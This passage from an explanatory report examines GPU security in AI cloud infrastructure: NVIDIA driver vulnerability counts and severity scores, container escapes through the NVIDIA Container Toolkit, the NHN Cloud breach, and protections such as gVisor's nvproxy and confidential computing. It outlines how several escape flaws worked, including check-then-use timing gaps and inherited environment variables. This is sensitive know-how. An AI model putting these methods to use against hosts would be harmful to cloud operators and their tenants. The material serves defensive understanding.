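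Quarkslab tested how two of these modules allocate and manage memory. Bastide probed them by hand and found a null-pointer dereference and a use-after-free, both of which an unprivileged program could trigger. A proof of concept that used both flaws could read and write kernel memory on a laptop running Ubuntu. Bastide did not test the attack from inside a container or on a data-centre GPU.

The October 2025 bulletin lists only a crash (denial of service) as a likely consequence of what appears to be the first flaw. That is reasonable for the flaw by itself, but Quarkslab's result depended on this flaw. An operator who installs only the fixes for flaws that look serious on their own could miss one that helps an attacker exploit another.

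NVIDIA released its fixes on 9 October 2025, and Quarkslab published its detailed article five days later. Quarkslab followed the usual practice of waiting for a fix, but operators who needed more than five days to update were still running the vulnerable driver when the details came out. When heise online covered the update in *Malicious code gaps in Nvidia GPU drivers closed*, it had no reports of attacks.

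Other outsiders have kept finding flaws in the open modules. Schock mentions two more, NvRoot and ForgePtr, which security researchers published in November 2026. The GPUBreach team had found others in how the driver handles data from the GPU. These researchers looked for particular kinds of mistake in particular parts of the driver. Nobody outside NVIDIA has published an audit of the whole driver.

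### Why the total rose

Only four months passed between the bulletin with 14 flaws and the one with 114. NVIDIA's programmers are unlikely to have introduced a hundred new flaws in that time. Most were probably in the code already, and either people found them faster or NVIDIA changed how it reported them.

The open source code makes flaws easier to find, but it can't fully explain the timing. The code had been public for more than two years when NVIDIA's October 2024 bulletin listed a single flaw in the Linux display driver, and it was equally open in May 2026 and in September.

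There is little direct evidence that AI tools that search code for flaws caused this sudden rise in GPU driver flaws, though they are a plausible explanation. HardverFokusz.hu gives no reason for the high total, Quarkslab found its two flaws by hand, and Schock doesn't say how Daniels found the December flaw. To settle the question, NVIDIA would have to say how many of the 114 flaws AI tools found.

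NVIDIA may also have changed how it reports flaws. A company can give each flaw its own CVE number or group related flaws under one, and it can publish flaws that its own staff found or fix them silently. GCVE counted 326 CVE records that NVIDIA issued within 180 days, or almost two a day. But the count is undated and there is no count for an earlier period, so it can't show whether NVIDIA's reporting changed before the driver total jumped.

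### AMD, Intel, Google and Amazon

NVIDIA's numbers aren't enough to judge whether its drivers are worse than other makers'. AMD also publishes notices, including the ones on leftover data in GPU memory and registers. But researchers found several of those flaws by testing for leftover data, and a search for permission errors in AMD's driver could produce very different results. AMD's notices may also group flaws differently, so a simple count would be misleading.

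Much less is public about Intel's GPUs and the AI chips designed by Google (TPUs) and Amazon (Trainium). Intel's small desktop computer passed the LeftoverLocals test, but that test doesn't measure driver quality. AWS's notice about CVE-2026-24194 concerns NVIDIA's driver on Amazon Linux, not Trainium.

The way companies supply chips also affects how much the public learns about their flaws. NVIDIA has to publish bulletins because thousands of outside administrators need to know when to update. Google and Amazon run most of their own chips in their own data centres, where they can fix host software without asking customers to do anything, so they may have little reason to announce the fixes. A short public record for these chips could mean that they have few flaws, that few outsiders can examine them, or that the companies fix flaws quietly.

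### What counts and scores measure

A bulletin lists flaws that the maker has already fixed, so a high count is bad news mainly for operators who are slow to update. Once an operator has installed the September update, the risk depends on the flaws that remain, and their number is unknown. At least one remained in September, CVE-2026-65152, which became public less than ten weeks later.

Researchers could estimate how many flaws remain undiscovered if two teams searched the same code independently. Suppose one team finds 40 flaws, the other finds 30, and 10 are on both lists. The second team found a quarter of the first team's flaws, so it probably found about a quarter of all the flaws, which would put the total at about 120. A small overlap would mean many flaws were still undiscovered. Researchers can't make this estimate from bulletins, because bulletins don't show which flaws several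 people found separately.

Severity scores are more informative than vulnerability counts, but they describe what an attack could do if someone carried it out. NVIDIA uses CVSS, a standard scale from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, which NVIDIA used for CVE-2026-65152, the score depends on how easy the attack is, how much harm it can cause, and whether the harm stays within what the flawed software controls.

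Take a flaw that an ordinary user on the machine can easily exploit, with the highest possible harm to secrecy, accuracy and availability of data. If the harm stays within that area, the score is 1.835 for ease plus 5.873 for harm. This gives 7.708, which the standard rounds up to 7.8. If the harm spreads further, the two numbers change slightly and the standard multiplies their sum by 1.08:

1.08 × (2.012 + 6.048) = 8.705, which rounds up to 8.8.

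A local attack can't score more than 8.4 unless its harm crosses a security boundary. CVE-2026-65152 is a local flaw with a score of 8.8, so NVIDIA must have judged that it crosses one. For anyone who relies on containers, that judgement is more useful than the difference between 7.8 and 8.8 suggests.

Organisations can rate the same flaws very differently. Dell gave its notice on the July 2025 driver flaws an overall impact of "High". Cybersecurity Help's *SB2025072938* (2025) rated each of seven flaws from that month "Low", including at least one on Dell's list. It noted that an attacker would need local access, which may explain the rating. If a company lets strangers run programs on its GPUs, every customer already has that access, so Dell's rating is probably the better guide for such a company.

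None of these ratings is evidence that anyone has exploited a flaw. CISA assessed the July 2025 flaw in the Windows installer on 5 August, three days after the flaw's CVE record came out, and recorded the possible technical impact as "total" and exploitation as "none". "None" means only that CISA knew of no attacks or public attack code on that date, and attacks could have begun later.

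## Container escapes through NVIDIA's container software

Before a container can use a GPU, a program has to place the driver's libraries and the GPU's device files inside it. That program is usually the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, an open-source set of libraries and tools that, like the driver, runs on the host with high privileges. Since 2024, researchers have found several flaws in the Toolkit that let code in a container take over the host without exploiting a driver flaw or flipping a bit in memory.

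### What the Toolkit does

A container starts from an image, a package of files that holds a program and most of what it needs to run. The GPU driver's libraries must match the host's driver, so the Toolkit adds them when the container starts.

Wiz describes how this works with Docker, a common program for running containers. The Toolkit becomes Docker's default way of starting containers and adds a step to the process. The host begins building the container, then runs the Toolkit's step, which mounts the libraries and device files (makes them appear inside the container without copying them). The host then applies the remaining security limits and starts the container's program.

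The Toolkit's step is risky because it runs on the host with high privileges, before many of the container's limits apply, and works among files chosen by whoever made the image. If the Toolkit mishandles one of those files, the damage happens on the host.

On Kubernetes clusters, NVIDIA's GPU Operator installs and manages the Toolkit automatically. Many AI platforms and ready-made virtual machines also include the Toolkit, so an administrator may be running it without having chosen to.

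Wiz's researchers originally wanted to know whether a shared GPU could expose one customer's models or prompts to another. While studying NVIDIA's software, they saw that the Toolkit gave attackers many opportunities, and they set the GPU research aside. Attackers may well also choose the Toolkit over the GPU, since they don't care which part of the boundary fails.

The table lists the three best-known flaws and one from 2026.

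| Flaw | Kind of error | Toolkit versions affected | Fixed in | Public since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | Time gap between a check and its use | Up to 1.16.1 | 1.16.2 | September 2024 |
| CVE-2025-23359 | The same, after an incomplete fix | Up to 1.17.3 | 1.17.4 | February 2025 |
| CVE-2025-23266 (NVIDIAScape) | Trust in settings from the image | Up to 1.17.7 | 1.17.8 | July 2025 |
| CVE-2026-24260 | Time gap between a check and its use | Up to 1.19.0 | 1.19.1 | July 2026 |

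### CVE-2024-0132

Wiz reported the first flaw to NVIDIA on 1 September 2024, and NVIDIA released a fix on 26 September. The flaw was a "time of check to time of use" error, in which a program checks that something is safe but acts on it later, when it may have changed. The Toolkit checked that certain file locations were inside the container, then mounted whatever it found there. A malicious image could redirect a location between those two steps, causing the Toolkit to mount the host's entire file system into the container.

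At first, the attacker could only read the host's files. Wiz turned this read access into full control of the host by reaching the software that manages its containers, which accepts commands from any program that can contact it. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore warned in *High Severity Vulnerability in NVIDIA Container Toolkit* (2024) that an attacker could run code and alter data on the host.

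Wiz confirmed that the flaw also caused the Toolkit to mount the host's files into containers running under gVisor, which Google's GKE Sandbox can use. gVisor did not prevent this because it filters requests from programs inside the container, and the Toolkit mounted the files from the host. Going from access to these files to full control required some adjustments on certain versions of Linux.

Wiz also tested the flaw on commercial services that run customers' models. *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage*, a conference talk by Ben-Sasson and Riancho (2025), described two cases. On Replicate, the researchers uploaded a model in a malicious container, escaped, and found the password to a central database that passed requests to customers' models. An attacker could have used it to read or interfere with other people's prompts and the models' answers. On DigitalOcean's Paperspace service, they found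 credentials for a Kubernetes cluster of more than 700 machines, which gave access to customers' models, source code and secrets. The researchers worked with both companies to fix the problems.

In both cases, most of the damage came from what the host could reach over the network, so giving each customer a separate GPU wouldn't have prevented it.

### An incomplete fix

CVE-2025-23359 arose from an incomplete fix of the first flaw. NVIDIA's security team found that the September patch could be bypassed, according to Wiz, and gave the bypass a separate CVE number. Wiz withheld the technical details until NVIDIA had fixed both flaws.

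Trend Micro's *Incomplete NVIDIA Patch to CVE-2024-0132 Exposes AI Infrastructure and Data* also found the September update incomplete. Trend Micro, a security company, runs the Zero Day Initiative, which buys newly found flaws and reports them to the software's makers. An advisory the initiative published on 19 February 2025 credits a Trend Micro researcher and describes the same result as before, in which code from a container could run on the host.

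An operator who promptly installed the September update therefore remained vulnerable for up to five months, probably without knowing it. Wiz's silence gave some protection, but the Toolkit is open source, so a skilled attacker could have found the gap by studying the first fix. By 11 April 2025, MITRE's *CVE-2025-23359* recorded that a proof of concept existed.

The flaw was in a compatibility feature that handles libraries supplied by the container. Wiz advises operators not to turn off a setting that stops the Toolkit from mounting these libraries. According to MITRE's record, programs that need the libraries can use them another way, but some containers may then not work across different driver versions.

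### NVIDIAScape

Nir Ohfeld and Shir Tamari of Wiz demonstrated the third flaw on 17 May 2025 at Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest where the Zero Day Initiative pays researchers to break into widely used products through flaws the makers don't yet know about. They won $30,000 for exploiting the Toolkit (Childs, 2025, *Pwn2Own Berlin 2025*). NVIDIA published its bulletin on 15 July, and Wiz released the details two days later under the name NVIDIAScape.

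In this flaw, the Toolkit ran a helper program on the host with full privileges and let it inherit environment variables from the container's image. These variables are named settings that can change how a program behaves. Whoever made the image could use them to make the helper run code of their choice and gain root access to the host, without relying on timing. The Toolkit should have discarded the variables before starting the helper.

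The attack was also easy to carry out. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* reports that it needed only a malicious library and a three-line file of instructions for building the container image. The GPUThor attack, by comparison, took days of preparation.

Wiz published the full attack two days after NVIDIA's bulletin, so many operators had little time to update first. Those who couldn't update could switch off the helper. CISA recorded no known exploitation on 18 July, according to GCVE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025), but that was just one day after Wiz published the attack.

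Avoiding one flaw could also expose an operator to another. The Toolkit can use the Container Device Interface (CDI), a standard way of describing devices to container software. Operators who used CDI were safe from the first flaw, CVE-2024-0132, because CDI bypassed the vulnerable code. But NVIDIAScape affected every version up to 1.17.7 in CDI mode, and only versions 1.17.5 to 1.17.7 outside it, which came out after the fix for CVE-2025-23359.

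The helper exploited in NVIDIAScape handles compatibility libraries, as did the code that contained the two earlier flaws. NVIDIA may have rebuilt that feature after the second fix and made a different mistake in the new code.

Wiz and NVIDIA disagree about which GPU Operator versions are affected. Wiz lists versions up to 25.3.1, while The Hacker News reports that NVIDIA lists versions up to 25.3.0 and names 25.3.1 as the fixed release. NVIDIA's account is probably right, since Wiz's own instructions for older installations apply to versions before 25.3.1. CVE-2024-0132 affected Operator versions up to 24.6.1 and was fixed in 24.6.2.

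### What the 37% figure counts

Wiz estimated that NVIDIAScape could affect about 37% of cloud environments. The estimate comes from an analysis of more than 100,000 public cloud environments, according to SC Media's *3-line exploit revealed for critical NVIDIA Container Toolkit flaw*. For CVE-2024-0132, Wiz had estimated over 35%.

Wiz sells cloud security, and its articles on these flaws direct customers to a tool in its product that finds vulnerable machines, so a large figure helps its business. The figure may still be right, and few others can examine so many cloud environments, but nobody outside the company has checked the figure. If the sample consists largely of Wiz's customers, it may not represent cloud users in general.

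The 37% figure is also a share of environments, not machines. An environment is presumably one organisation's cloud set-up, which may contain thousands of machines. If one vulnerable copy of the Toolkit is enough for an environment to count, the share of vulnerable machines could be far lower.

The 37% figure also doesn't measure how many environments an attacker could break into, because the attacker has to get a malicious image running on a vulnerable host. Anyone with an account can do this on a service that runs customers' images. At a company that runs only images it built itself, an attacker would first have to tamper with an image or trick an employee into using a bad one. Both organisations count equally towards the 37%, although the service is in much more danger.

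### More flaws in 2025 and 2026

The Toolkit had other flaws during this period. GCVE lists CVE-2024-0135, which affected versions up to 1.17.0 and could let an attacker run code and gain higher privileges. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23267* (2025) describes a flaw disclosed alongside NVIDIAScape, in which a malicious image could make another of the Toolkit's start-up steps follow a misleading link between files. This might let an attacker alter data or cause a crash.

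At Pwn2Own Berlin in May 2026, three teams tried to exploit the Toolkit and two succeeded. Childs (2026) reported in *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* that a researcher from IBM won $50,000 on the first day for an attack that needed only one flaw, and that two others won $25,000 the next day with a use-after-free, a memory error also common in GPU drivers. Trend Micro's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026) withheld the details because the makers still had time to prepare fixes. It noted that an attacker would first need some access to the container environment, which customers of a container service already have.

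On 1 July 2026, NVIDIA disclosed CVE-2026-24260, another flaw caused by a gap between check and use. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) lists GPU Operator versions up to 26.3.1 as affected, along with the Toolkit versions in the table. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* rates its severity at 8.5 and indicates that the harm can spread beyond the flawed software. Red Hat offers no workaround that meets its standards, so its customers have to update.

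CVE-2026-24260 might be the flaw that the IBM researcher used, since NVIDIA disclosed it about seven weeks after the contest, but no public source connects them. It is probably not the flaw from the second day, which was a different kind of error.

This was at least the third flaw of the same kind in the Toolkit in less than two years. Fixing one gap between check and use doesn't remove others, and the Toolkit still has to work with files an attacker may have chosen.

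### Why Wiz recommends a second barrier

Attackers could exploit these flaws without defeating page tables or MIG, so the flaws don't show how well GPU hardware separates tenants' memory. NVIDIA could fix them with software updates. But the three best-known flaws each removed the whole container boundary. An attacker with root access to the host can, for example, copy a model's weights from the host's disk even if MIG keeps every tenant's GPU memory perfectly separate.

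Wiz concludes that containers "are not a strong security barrier." It advises designers to assume that some part of the system has an undiscovered flaw, and to add at least one stronger barrier, such as a virtual machine. The company has a commercial interest in people worrying about cloud security, but the repeated escapes support its advice. If the Toolkit runs inside a virtual machine that serves only one customer, an attacker who escapes from a container still has to escape from the virtual machine.

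Ben-Sasson and Riancho also suggest gVisor as a safer kind of container, but it didn't stop CVE-2024-0132 in Wiz's own tests. To contain this kind of flaw, the second barrier has to enclose the Toolkit itself.

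## Attacks observed in deployed systems

Researchers found most of the weaknesses described so far in laboratories, at contests or by reading source code. Confirmed attacks on real victims through GPU software are much rarer. The one most relevant to AI is a breach that a South Korean cloud company disclosed on 6 December 2026. Attackers had exploited GPU drivers on phones three years earlier.

### The breach at NHN Cloud

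NHN Cloud, a subsidiary of the internet company NHN, runs South Korea's National AI Data Center in Gwangju. The centre opened in October 2023 and serves about 200 institutions and commercial clients, according to *Hackers Breach South Korea's National AI Data Center via Nvidia GPU Driver* (Faisal, 2026). It uses NVIDIA H100s alongside Korean AI chips, according to The Asia Business Daily's *From GPU Acquisition to Operations... Platform for Enhanced Efficiency*.

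NHN Cloud confirmed in a notice on its website that an outsider had gained access to its cloud service and installed malware. According to the company's account in 이 (2026), *NHN클라우드 광주 데이터센터 해킹…“피해 규모 조사 중”*, the first attempt came at about 5:25 a.m. on 29 November. The attacker exploited a flaw in an NVIDIA GPU driver to enter a container. NHN also found signs that some customers' virtual servers, running on a compromised hypervisor, had communicated with outside systems. Faisal adds that the malware had infected hypervisors.

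Spider's Web's *Wielki włam hakerów do państwowego centrum. Tak się kończy brak aktualizacji sterowników* (2026) dates the discovery to 5 December, six days after the first attempt. NHN then blocked two outside addresses, isolated the machines the attacker had used, and reported the breach to the Korea Internet and Security Agency. NHN is notifying affected customers individually.

All of this comes from NHN. These early press reports don't quote the agency or NVIDIA, so they don't independently confirm that a driver flaw allowed the breach. NHN has no obvious reason to invent one, but companies often revise their first explanation of a breach as they learn more.

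| Question | What NHN has said, according to press reports | What is still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| How did the attacker get in? | Through a flaw in an NVIDIA GPU driver | The CVE number, the driver version, and whether a fix was available |
| How far did the attacker get? | Malware reached some hypervisors | How the attacker got there from the container |
| Which customers were affected? | Some virtual servers contacted outside systems | How many customers, and what the servers sent |
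| What did the attacker take? | No confirmed leak of personal data | Whether the attacker copied models, code or other files |
| Who was the attacker? | Nothing | Identity and motive |

NHN's statement covers only personal data, which doesn't include model weights, so it could be true even if an attacker copied a customer's model. Anyone who controls a hypervisor can usually read the memory of the virtual machines it runs, unless confidential computing protects that memory.

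Press reports also differ on how much the attacker could see. According to Faisal, NHN said the content of services on the affected servers had been exposed. 东方财富网's *英伟达GPU驱动漏洞成突破口 韩国云厂商称数据中心遭网络攻击* (2026), a Chinese report on the same notice, describes the content only as being at risk of exposure. The weaker claim is safer to rely on because NHN was still investigating.

Another open question is whether NHN could have prevented the breach by updating its driver. The Spider's Web headline attributes the breach to missing updates, but the article cites only unconfirmed claims that the driver was old and unpatched. If those claims are right, the breach was a maintenance failure, and operators who update promptly were safe from it. If the attacker instead used a flaw that NVIDIA hadn't fixed, every operator with the same driver was exposed.

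None of these reports connects the breach to a particular CVE. NVIDIA disclosed CVE-2026-65152, the faulty permission check in its Linux driver, one day after NHN's notice, but the timing isn't evidence of a link. KBY Technologies' *NHN Cloud Nvidia GPU Driver Breach* (2026) adds that NHN didn't link the breach to the flaws in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit either.

### How the attacker could have reached the hypervisors

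Aside from the question of the hypervisors, NHN's account, as reported, does not explain how the attacker first gained access. A driver flaw normally helps an attacker get out of a container, not into one, because only a program already running on the machine can send requests to the driver. The attacker was therefore probably running code in Gwangju before exploiting the flaw. They could have rented a server, stolen a customer's password or broken into a service connected to the internet.

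The attacker could have moved from the container to the hypervisors in at least three ways, and each would mean a different part of the containment boundary failed.

The simplest explanation is that the container ran directly on a server that also hosted virtual machines. KVM, a common Linux hypervisor, and the kernel part of NVIDIA's driver run in the host's operating system kernel, so in that case one driver flaw could have given the attacker control of both. KBY Technologies considers it plausible that the attacker got from the container to the host through the driver, but stresses that this is its own reading, not NHN's account.

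Alternatively, the container may have run inside a virtual machine. The attacker would then have needed a second flaw to escape the virtual machine, perhaps in the hypervisor or NVIDIA's vGPU manager. This explanation would be the most worrying for other cloud providers, because they rely on virtual machines to separate customers.

The attacker may also have used stolen credentials, without needing to exploit another flaw. According to 东方财富网, NHN shut down the programming interface of an operations-management tool after confirming that the attacker had compromised it. The company also revoked credentials it suspected had leaked. Administrators use such tools to control many servers at once, so an attacker with access to one could install malware on several hypervisors with ordinary commands. Wiz's researchers had reached a whole cluster on Paperspace in a similar way.

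The reported clean-up is most consistent with stolen credentials, which would also explain how the malware reached more than one hypervisor. But the attacker could instead have reached the hypervisors some other way and then taken over the tool.

钛媒体's *英伟达GPU被曝存在漏洞*, relaying Chinese state television, reports that the attacker used the driver flaw to enter the hypervisor and doesn't mention a container. That would fit the simplest explanation, in which the driver and the hypervisor shared a kernel, but the item is only a paragraph long and may have left out a step.

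### Exploited flaws in phone GPU drivers

Android runs each app in a sandbox that stops it from reading other apps' data. But apps need the GPU to draw on the screen, so they can send requests to a GPU driver in the operating system kernel. An attacker who controls one app can try to exploit that driver and take over the phone, much as an attacker in a container can try to take over a server.

In October 2023, the chip designer Arm disclosed a flaw, CVE-2023-4211, in the kernel driver for its Mali GPUs. The flaw let an ordinary program access GPU memory that the driver had already freed. Arm said only that there was evidence of possible "limited, targeted exploitation", but Google told TechTarget that an unnamed spyware vendor was exploiting the flaw. Arm credited the discovery to Maddie Stone of Google's Threat Analysis Group, which tracks serious attackers, and Jann Horn of Google's Project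 Zero, which looks for unknown flaws.

Qualcomm used the same phrase, "limited, targeted exploitation", about flaws in its Adreno GPUs, and The Record noted that the company gave few other details. Mali GPUs are in phones from Google, Samsung, Huawei and Xiaomi, among others, and Adreno GPUs are in many other Android phones. Zero Day Engineering explains that the two have incompatible designs and separate drivers. The attackers had therefore found usable flaws in two different codebases.

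In this period, attackers also exploited CVE-2023-33063, a Qualcomm flaw that Zero Day Engineering traced to the driver for a signal processor, which is a separate part of the chip from the GPU. Counting it as a GPU attack would overstate the evidence.

### What carries over to data centres

The Mali flaw resembles many in NVIDIA's bulletins, and this kind of kernel driver bug can let an attacker escape a container as well as a phone's sandbox. The phone attacks also show that well-funded attackers consider GPU drivers worth studying.

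The flaws don't carry over to NVIDIA's data-centre driver, which is separate code. The memory also differs. A phone's GPU and main processor use the same memory chips, so a page the GPU has freed may next hold operating system data. An attacker who can still access that page may be able to take over the phone. A data-centre GPU usually has its own memory, where a freed page is more likely to go to another GPU program. A similar flaw there would threaten other tenants' data first and the host less directly, although NVIDIA's driver also manages some host memory.

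A cloud provider can also put each customer in a separate virtual machine. Phone apps normally have no such barrier, so an attacker who takes over the kernel controls almost everything on the phone.

In other ways, data centres are easier targets. A spyware vendor first has to get its code onto a particular person's phone, often by exploiting another flaw or tricking the owner, whereas an attacker can pay to run code on a GPU cloud. One server may also hold the data of many customers, so a successful attack can be worth more.

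### Attacks that nobody has reported

None of the papers, vendor notices and press reports cited so far describes a confirmed attack on a real victim that used leftover GPU memory, MIG side channels or GPU Rowhammer. OffSeq lists no confirmed use of GPUThor, the Rowhammer attack that overcame ECC. That listing is a weak source because it also includes the claim that nobody had shown the attack could run an attacker's code, although the GPUThor team had gained root access.

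Attackers have also had little time to use GPUThor. According to The Next Web, the researchers planned to release their code on 15 November 2026, three weeks before NHN's notice. Until that release, an attacker would have had to rebuild the method from the paper.

The lack of reports is stronger evidence that attacks are rare if attacks are likely to become public. If each attack independently has a chance p of becoming public, the chance of hearing about none of n attacks is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 50 attacks with a 10% chance each, that is about 0.5%, so the lack of reports would be strong evidence that there had been fewer than 50. With a 1% chance each, it rises to about 61%, which makes no reports the most likely outcome even if there had been 50 attacks.

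The share of quiet attacks on GPUs that become public may be close to 1%. An attack becomes public only if it leaves a trace, someone recognises the trace, and that person or their employer publishes it. If the chances of these were 20%, 25% and 20%, the combined chance would be 1%. Nobody has measured the real figures, and they must vary a lot between techniques.

Rowhammer is the most likely of the three to leave traces. OSG passes on NVIDIA's advice to watch for memory errors, unexpected GPU resets and row remapping, in which the GPU replaces a faulty row of memory with a spare. But ordinary hardware faults cause the same events, so an administrator who sees them may replace the card without suspecting an attack.

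Side-channel spying and reading leftover memory both look like normal work, so an operator could keep every GPU log and still find no trace of a successful theft.

The NHN breach left evidence outside the GPU. Press reports describe malware on hypervisors and network traffic from customers' servers, both of which investigators know how to look for. A tenant who copied a neighbour's prompts from data left in GPU memory would need no malware on the host and could send the prompts out through their own rented server.

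Companies also choose what to disclose. Spider's Web reports that Korean rules gave NHN 24 hours after discovering the breach to report it to the authorities. The company's public notice still left out the flaw, the driver version and the number of customers affected. NHN may not have known all of these yet, or it may have withheld details that could help other attackers. A company with no duty to report and no visible damage to explain has even less reason to publish anything.

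Official lists can also lag behind. CISA added CVE-2023-33063, the signal-processor flaw, to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities on 5 December 2023, about two months after Qualcomm had warned of attacks. Anyone who checked only the catalogue in November could have wrongly concluded that nobody was exploiting the flaw.

Outsiders also have fewer chances to investigate a cloud server than a phone. Someone who suspects spyware can hand their phone to a specialist, but a cloud customer can usually examine only their own virtual machine, not the hypervisor, the vGPU manager or the other tenants. Only the provider can examine these, and it may not want to publish what it finds.

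The lack of reports is some evidence that certain kinds of attack are uncommon. If criminals were regularly crashing shared GPUs with Rowhammer or demanding ransoms for stolen models, some victims would probably have spoken up. Hardware attacks have probably also been rare so far because attackers have had easier options, such as NVIDIAScape. As long as some operators run unpatched drivers and container software, most attackers have little reason to flip bits or time caches.

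## How well the main protections hold up

Installing updates promptly fixes only known flaws. To limit the damage from the rest, operators mainly rely on virtual machines, filters that check requests to the GPU driver, and confidential computing.

### A virtual machine with a whole GPU

When a virtual machine has a whole GPU to itself, an attacker who exploits a flaw in NVIDIA's driver gains control of only the guest, where the driver runs. The processor translates every guest address a second time, using tables that only the hypervisor can change and that map only to the guest's own memory. The IOMMU similarly limits which memory the GPU can access.

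The same limits contain escapes through NVIDIA's Container Toolkit and should contain GPUBreach, the Rowhammer attack by Lin and colleagues. This separation works only between virtual machines, so if a service runs eight users' containers in one virtual machine, an attacker who escapes one container can reach the other seven users' data.

Hypervisors have flaws too. KBY Technologies' *KVM CVE-2026-99312* (2026) describes one in KVM, the Linux hypervisor, that lets a guest virtual machine reach the host's memory. It affects only servers with AMD processors that allow guests to run their own hypervisors, and administrators can block the attack by changing one setting. Debian's stable releases still lacked a fix on 21 November 2026.

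The GPU's firmware also stays in place below every customer's virtual machine. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), first released as *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, traces how an H100 starts up. The driver sends the GPU much of its firmware, which the GPU runs only if it carries NVIDIA's signature. This stops customers from installing their own firmware, but signed firmware can still have flaws, and NVIDIA's September 2026 bulletin listed some.

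A GPU can also retain traces of one customer's use when the next customer starts using it. The H100 can keep some settings in a chip that holds its contents without power. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports having to restart the server between tests because earlier programs could leave a GPU slow and apparently fully busy. That fault affected speed, not secrecy, but it shows that ending a program doesn't always return a GPU to a clean state.

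The cloud provider therefore has to reset the card and clear its memory between customers, who can't verify that it does. AWS's promise to keep even its own staff away from customers' data on G7e machines implies that it takes this step.

Servers with several GPUs have more shared parts. In the NVBleed tests, a spy in one virtual machine could see the NVLink traffic of another virtual machine, although nobody has shown this on current hardware. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) reports a signal between separate GPUs that use the same host memory. If that signal also crosses between virtual machines, a customer who wants no leakage would have to rent the whole server.

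None of this protects a customer from whoever runs the host. With confidential computing off, the host's administrators can freely access the GPU's memory and change its settings, according to Gu and colleagues.

### Filtering requests to the driver

gVisor's developers let sandboxed programs reach the host's GPU driver through a component called nvproxy. In June 2023, Perot (2023), in *Running Stable Diffusion on GPU with gVisor*, showed an image generator running entirely inside the sandbox. At that point they had tested only some AI programs, on four GPU models and with specific driver versions.

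A program in the sandbox opens gVisor's imitation of the GPU's device file, so gVisor receives the program's requests before the host driver does. nvproxy rejects any request that isn't on its list of those supported for the host's driver version. It copies each supported request into gVisor's memory, corrects any addresses that make sense only inside the sandbox, and sends the copy to the host driver. The host driver carries out the request, and gVisor returns the result to the program.

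According to the reference documentation on pkg.go.dev, the list covers ordinary requests, requests to the driver's memory manager, control commands, and the types of object a program may create. gVisor's *package nvproxy* also provides rules for seccomp, a Linux feature that restricts which system calls a program can make. These rules would still apply to an attacker who took over gVisor itself.

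The main benefit of nvproxy is that an attacker can't exploit a flaw in a request it never forwards. One contributor counted 183 control commands that nvproxy recognises, while Gu and Valdez's team found 1,588 command types in NVIDIA's development kit. If both counts cover the same kind of command, which seems likely, nvproxy blocks almost 90% of these commands.

The requests a filter permits still reach the real driver, with values the program chose. They are the requests most programs need, such as those for allocating memory, and the two flaws Quarkslab found were in the modules that allocate and manage memory. A filter can't block these requests without stopping most programs from using the GPU.

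In 2026, an outside contributor, ibondarenko1, proposed a change to gVisor's code, *nvproxy*, and pointed out that two kinds of request reached the host driver with no check on their contents. gVisor's equivalent for Google's own AI chips checks every value. The proposal was still open, so it isn't proof of an exploitable flaw, and gVisor's developers may have had a reason to leave out the checks.

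nvproxy also can't see the commands that a program sends straight to the GPU. Rowhammer, timing attacks and reading leftover registers all use ordinary GPU programs, so the filter has nothing to reject. In the last stage of GPUBreach, the false messages reach the driver from the GPU, which also bypasses the filter.

The gVisor design document *Nvidia Driver Proxy* (2023) lists extra isolation between GPU workloads as a non-goal, so users get only the isolation that the driver and hardware provide.

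Because nvproxy's lists are specific to a driver version, an operator who needs an urgent driver update may have to wait until gVisor supports the new version. nvproxy is still worth using for containers that run untrusted code, but it only reduces their access to the host driver.

### How confidential computing works on a GPU

NVIDIA introduced confidential computing in its Hopper GPUs and continued it in Blackwell. The feature is meant to keep out even the machine's operator, and it relies on a confidential virtual machine. The main processor encrypts its memory with a key the hypervisor doesn't have. Intel's version of this virtual machine technology is called TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP.

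Data travels from that encrypted memory to the GPU over a link that the operator can tap. When the virtual machine starts, its driver and the GPU establish a shared secret, from which they derive separate keys for different purposes (44 on an H100). To send a prompt, software in the virtual machine encrypts it and puts it in a staging buffer, an area of host memory that the operator can read. The GPU fetches the encrypted prompt, checks that nobody has altered it, and decrypts it. Each message uses a new counter value, so the check fails if the operator resends an old message.

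The GPU puts the decrypted data in the compute protected region, a part of its main memory that a firewall blocks the host from accessing. Programs running in this region can't access memory outside it, so results can leave only through hardware that encrypts them. The firewall also hides most of the GPU's control registers. When Gu and colleagues read every register address on an H100, 7.94% of them returned a value with confidential computing off and 0.02% with it on. That still left 1,042 readable fields, and the researchers asked NVIDIA what they are for.

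Attestation is cryptographic proof of what is running. NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into each GPU during manufacture. On request, the GPU signs a report containing 64 records, including fingerprints of its firmware and configuration. A program in the virtual machine confirms that the signature traces back to NVIDIA, checks NVIDIA's servers for any revoked certificates, and compares the fingerprints with a list of approved values. The main processor supplies a similar report about the virtual machine. For full protection, a customer should send model weights or prompts only after both reports pass.

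### Whether GPU memory is encrypted

*CloakLM* (2026), a paper on preventing model theft, reports that NVIDIA does not encrypt the GPU's main memory on either Hopper or Blackwell. The firewall controls who may read the memory, but the weights are stored there in plaintext. Decrypting them for every token would be too slow. Gu and colleagues also state that code and data must be in plaintext in the GPU's memory while the GPU processes them.

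Asad and Grunseid appear to contradict this. They write in their introduction that confidential computing keeps data and weights encrypted "in GPU memory". But their list of what the system encrypts includes copies over PCI Express, the command channel and the NVLink connections between GPUs, not GPU memory. Their paper measures speed and assumes the security, so *CloakLM* is the better source on this point.

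Plaintext matters only to an attacker who gets past the firewall or reads the memory chips directly. On Hopper and Blackwell data-centre GPUs, these chips are inside the same package as the processor, and opening it would probably destroy the GPU. NVIDIA's threat model excludes such attacks. But an attacker who controlled the GPU from the inside would find the weights unencrypted.

### What it costs

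Asad and Grunseid measured the slowdown from confidential computing on a server with eight Blackwell B200 GPUs, using the same hardware and model files with it on and off.

| Workload on B200s | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| Language model on one GPU, tuned software | Under 1% |
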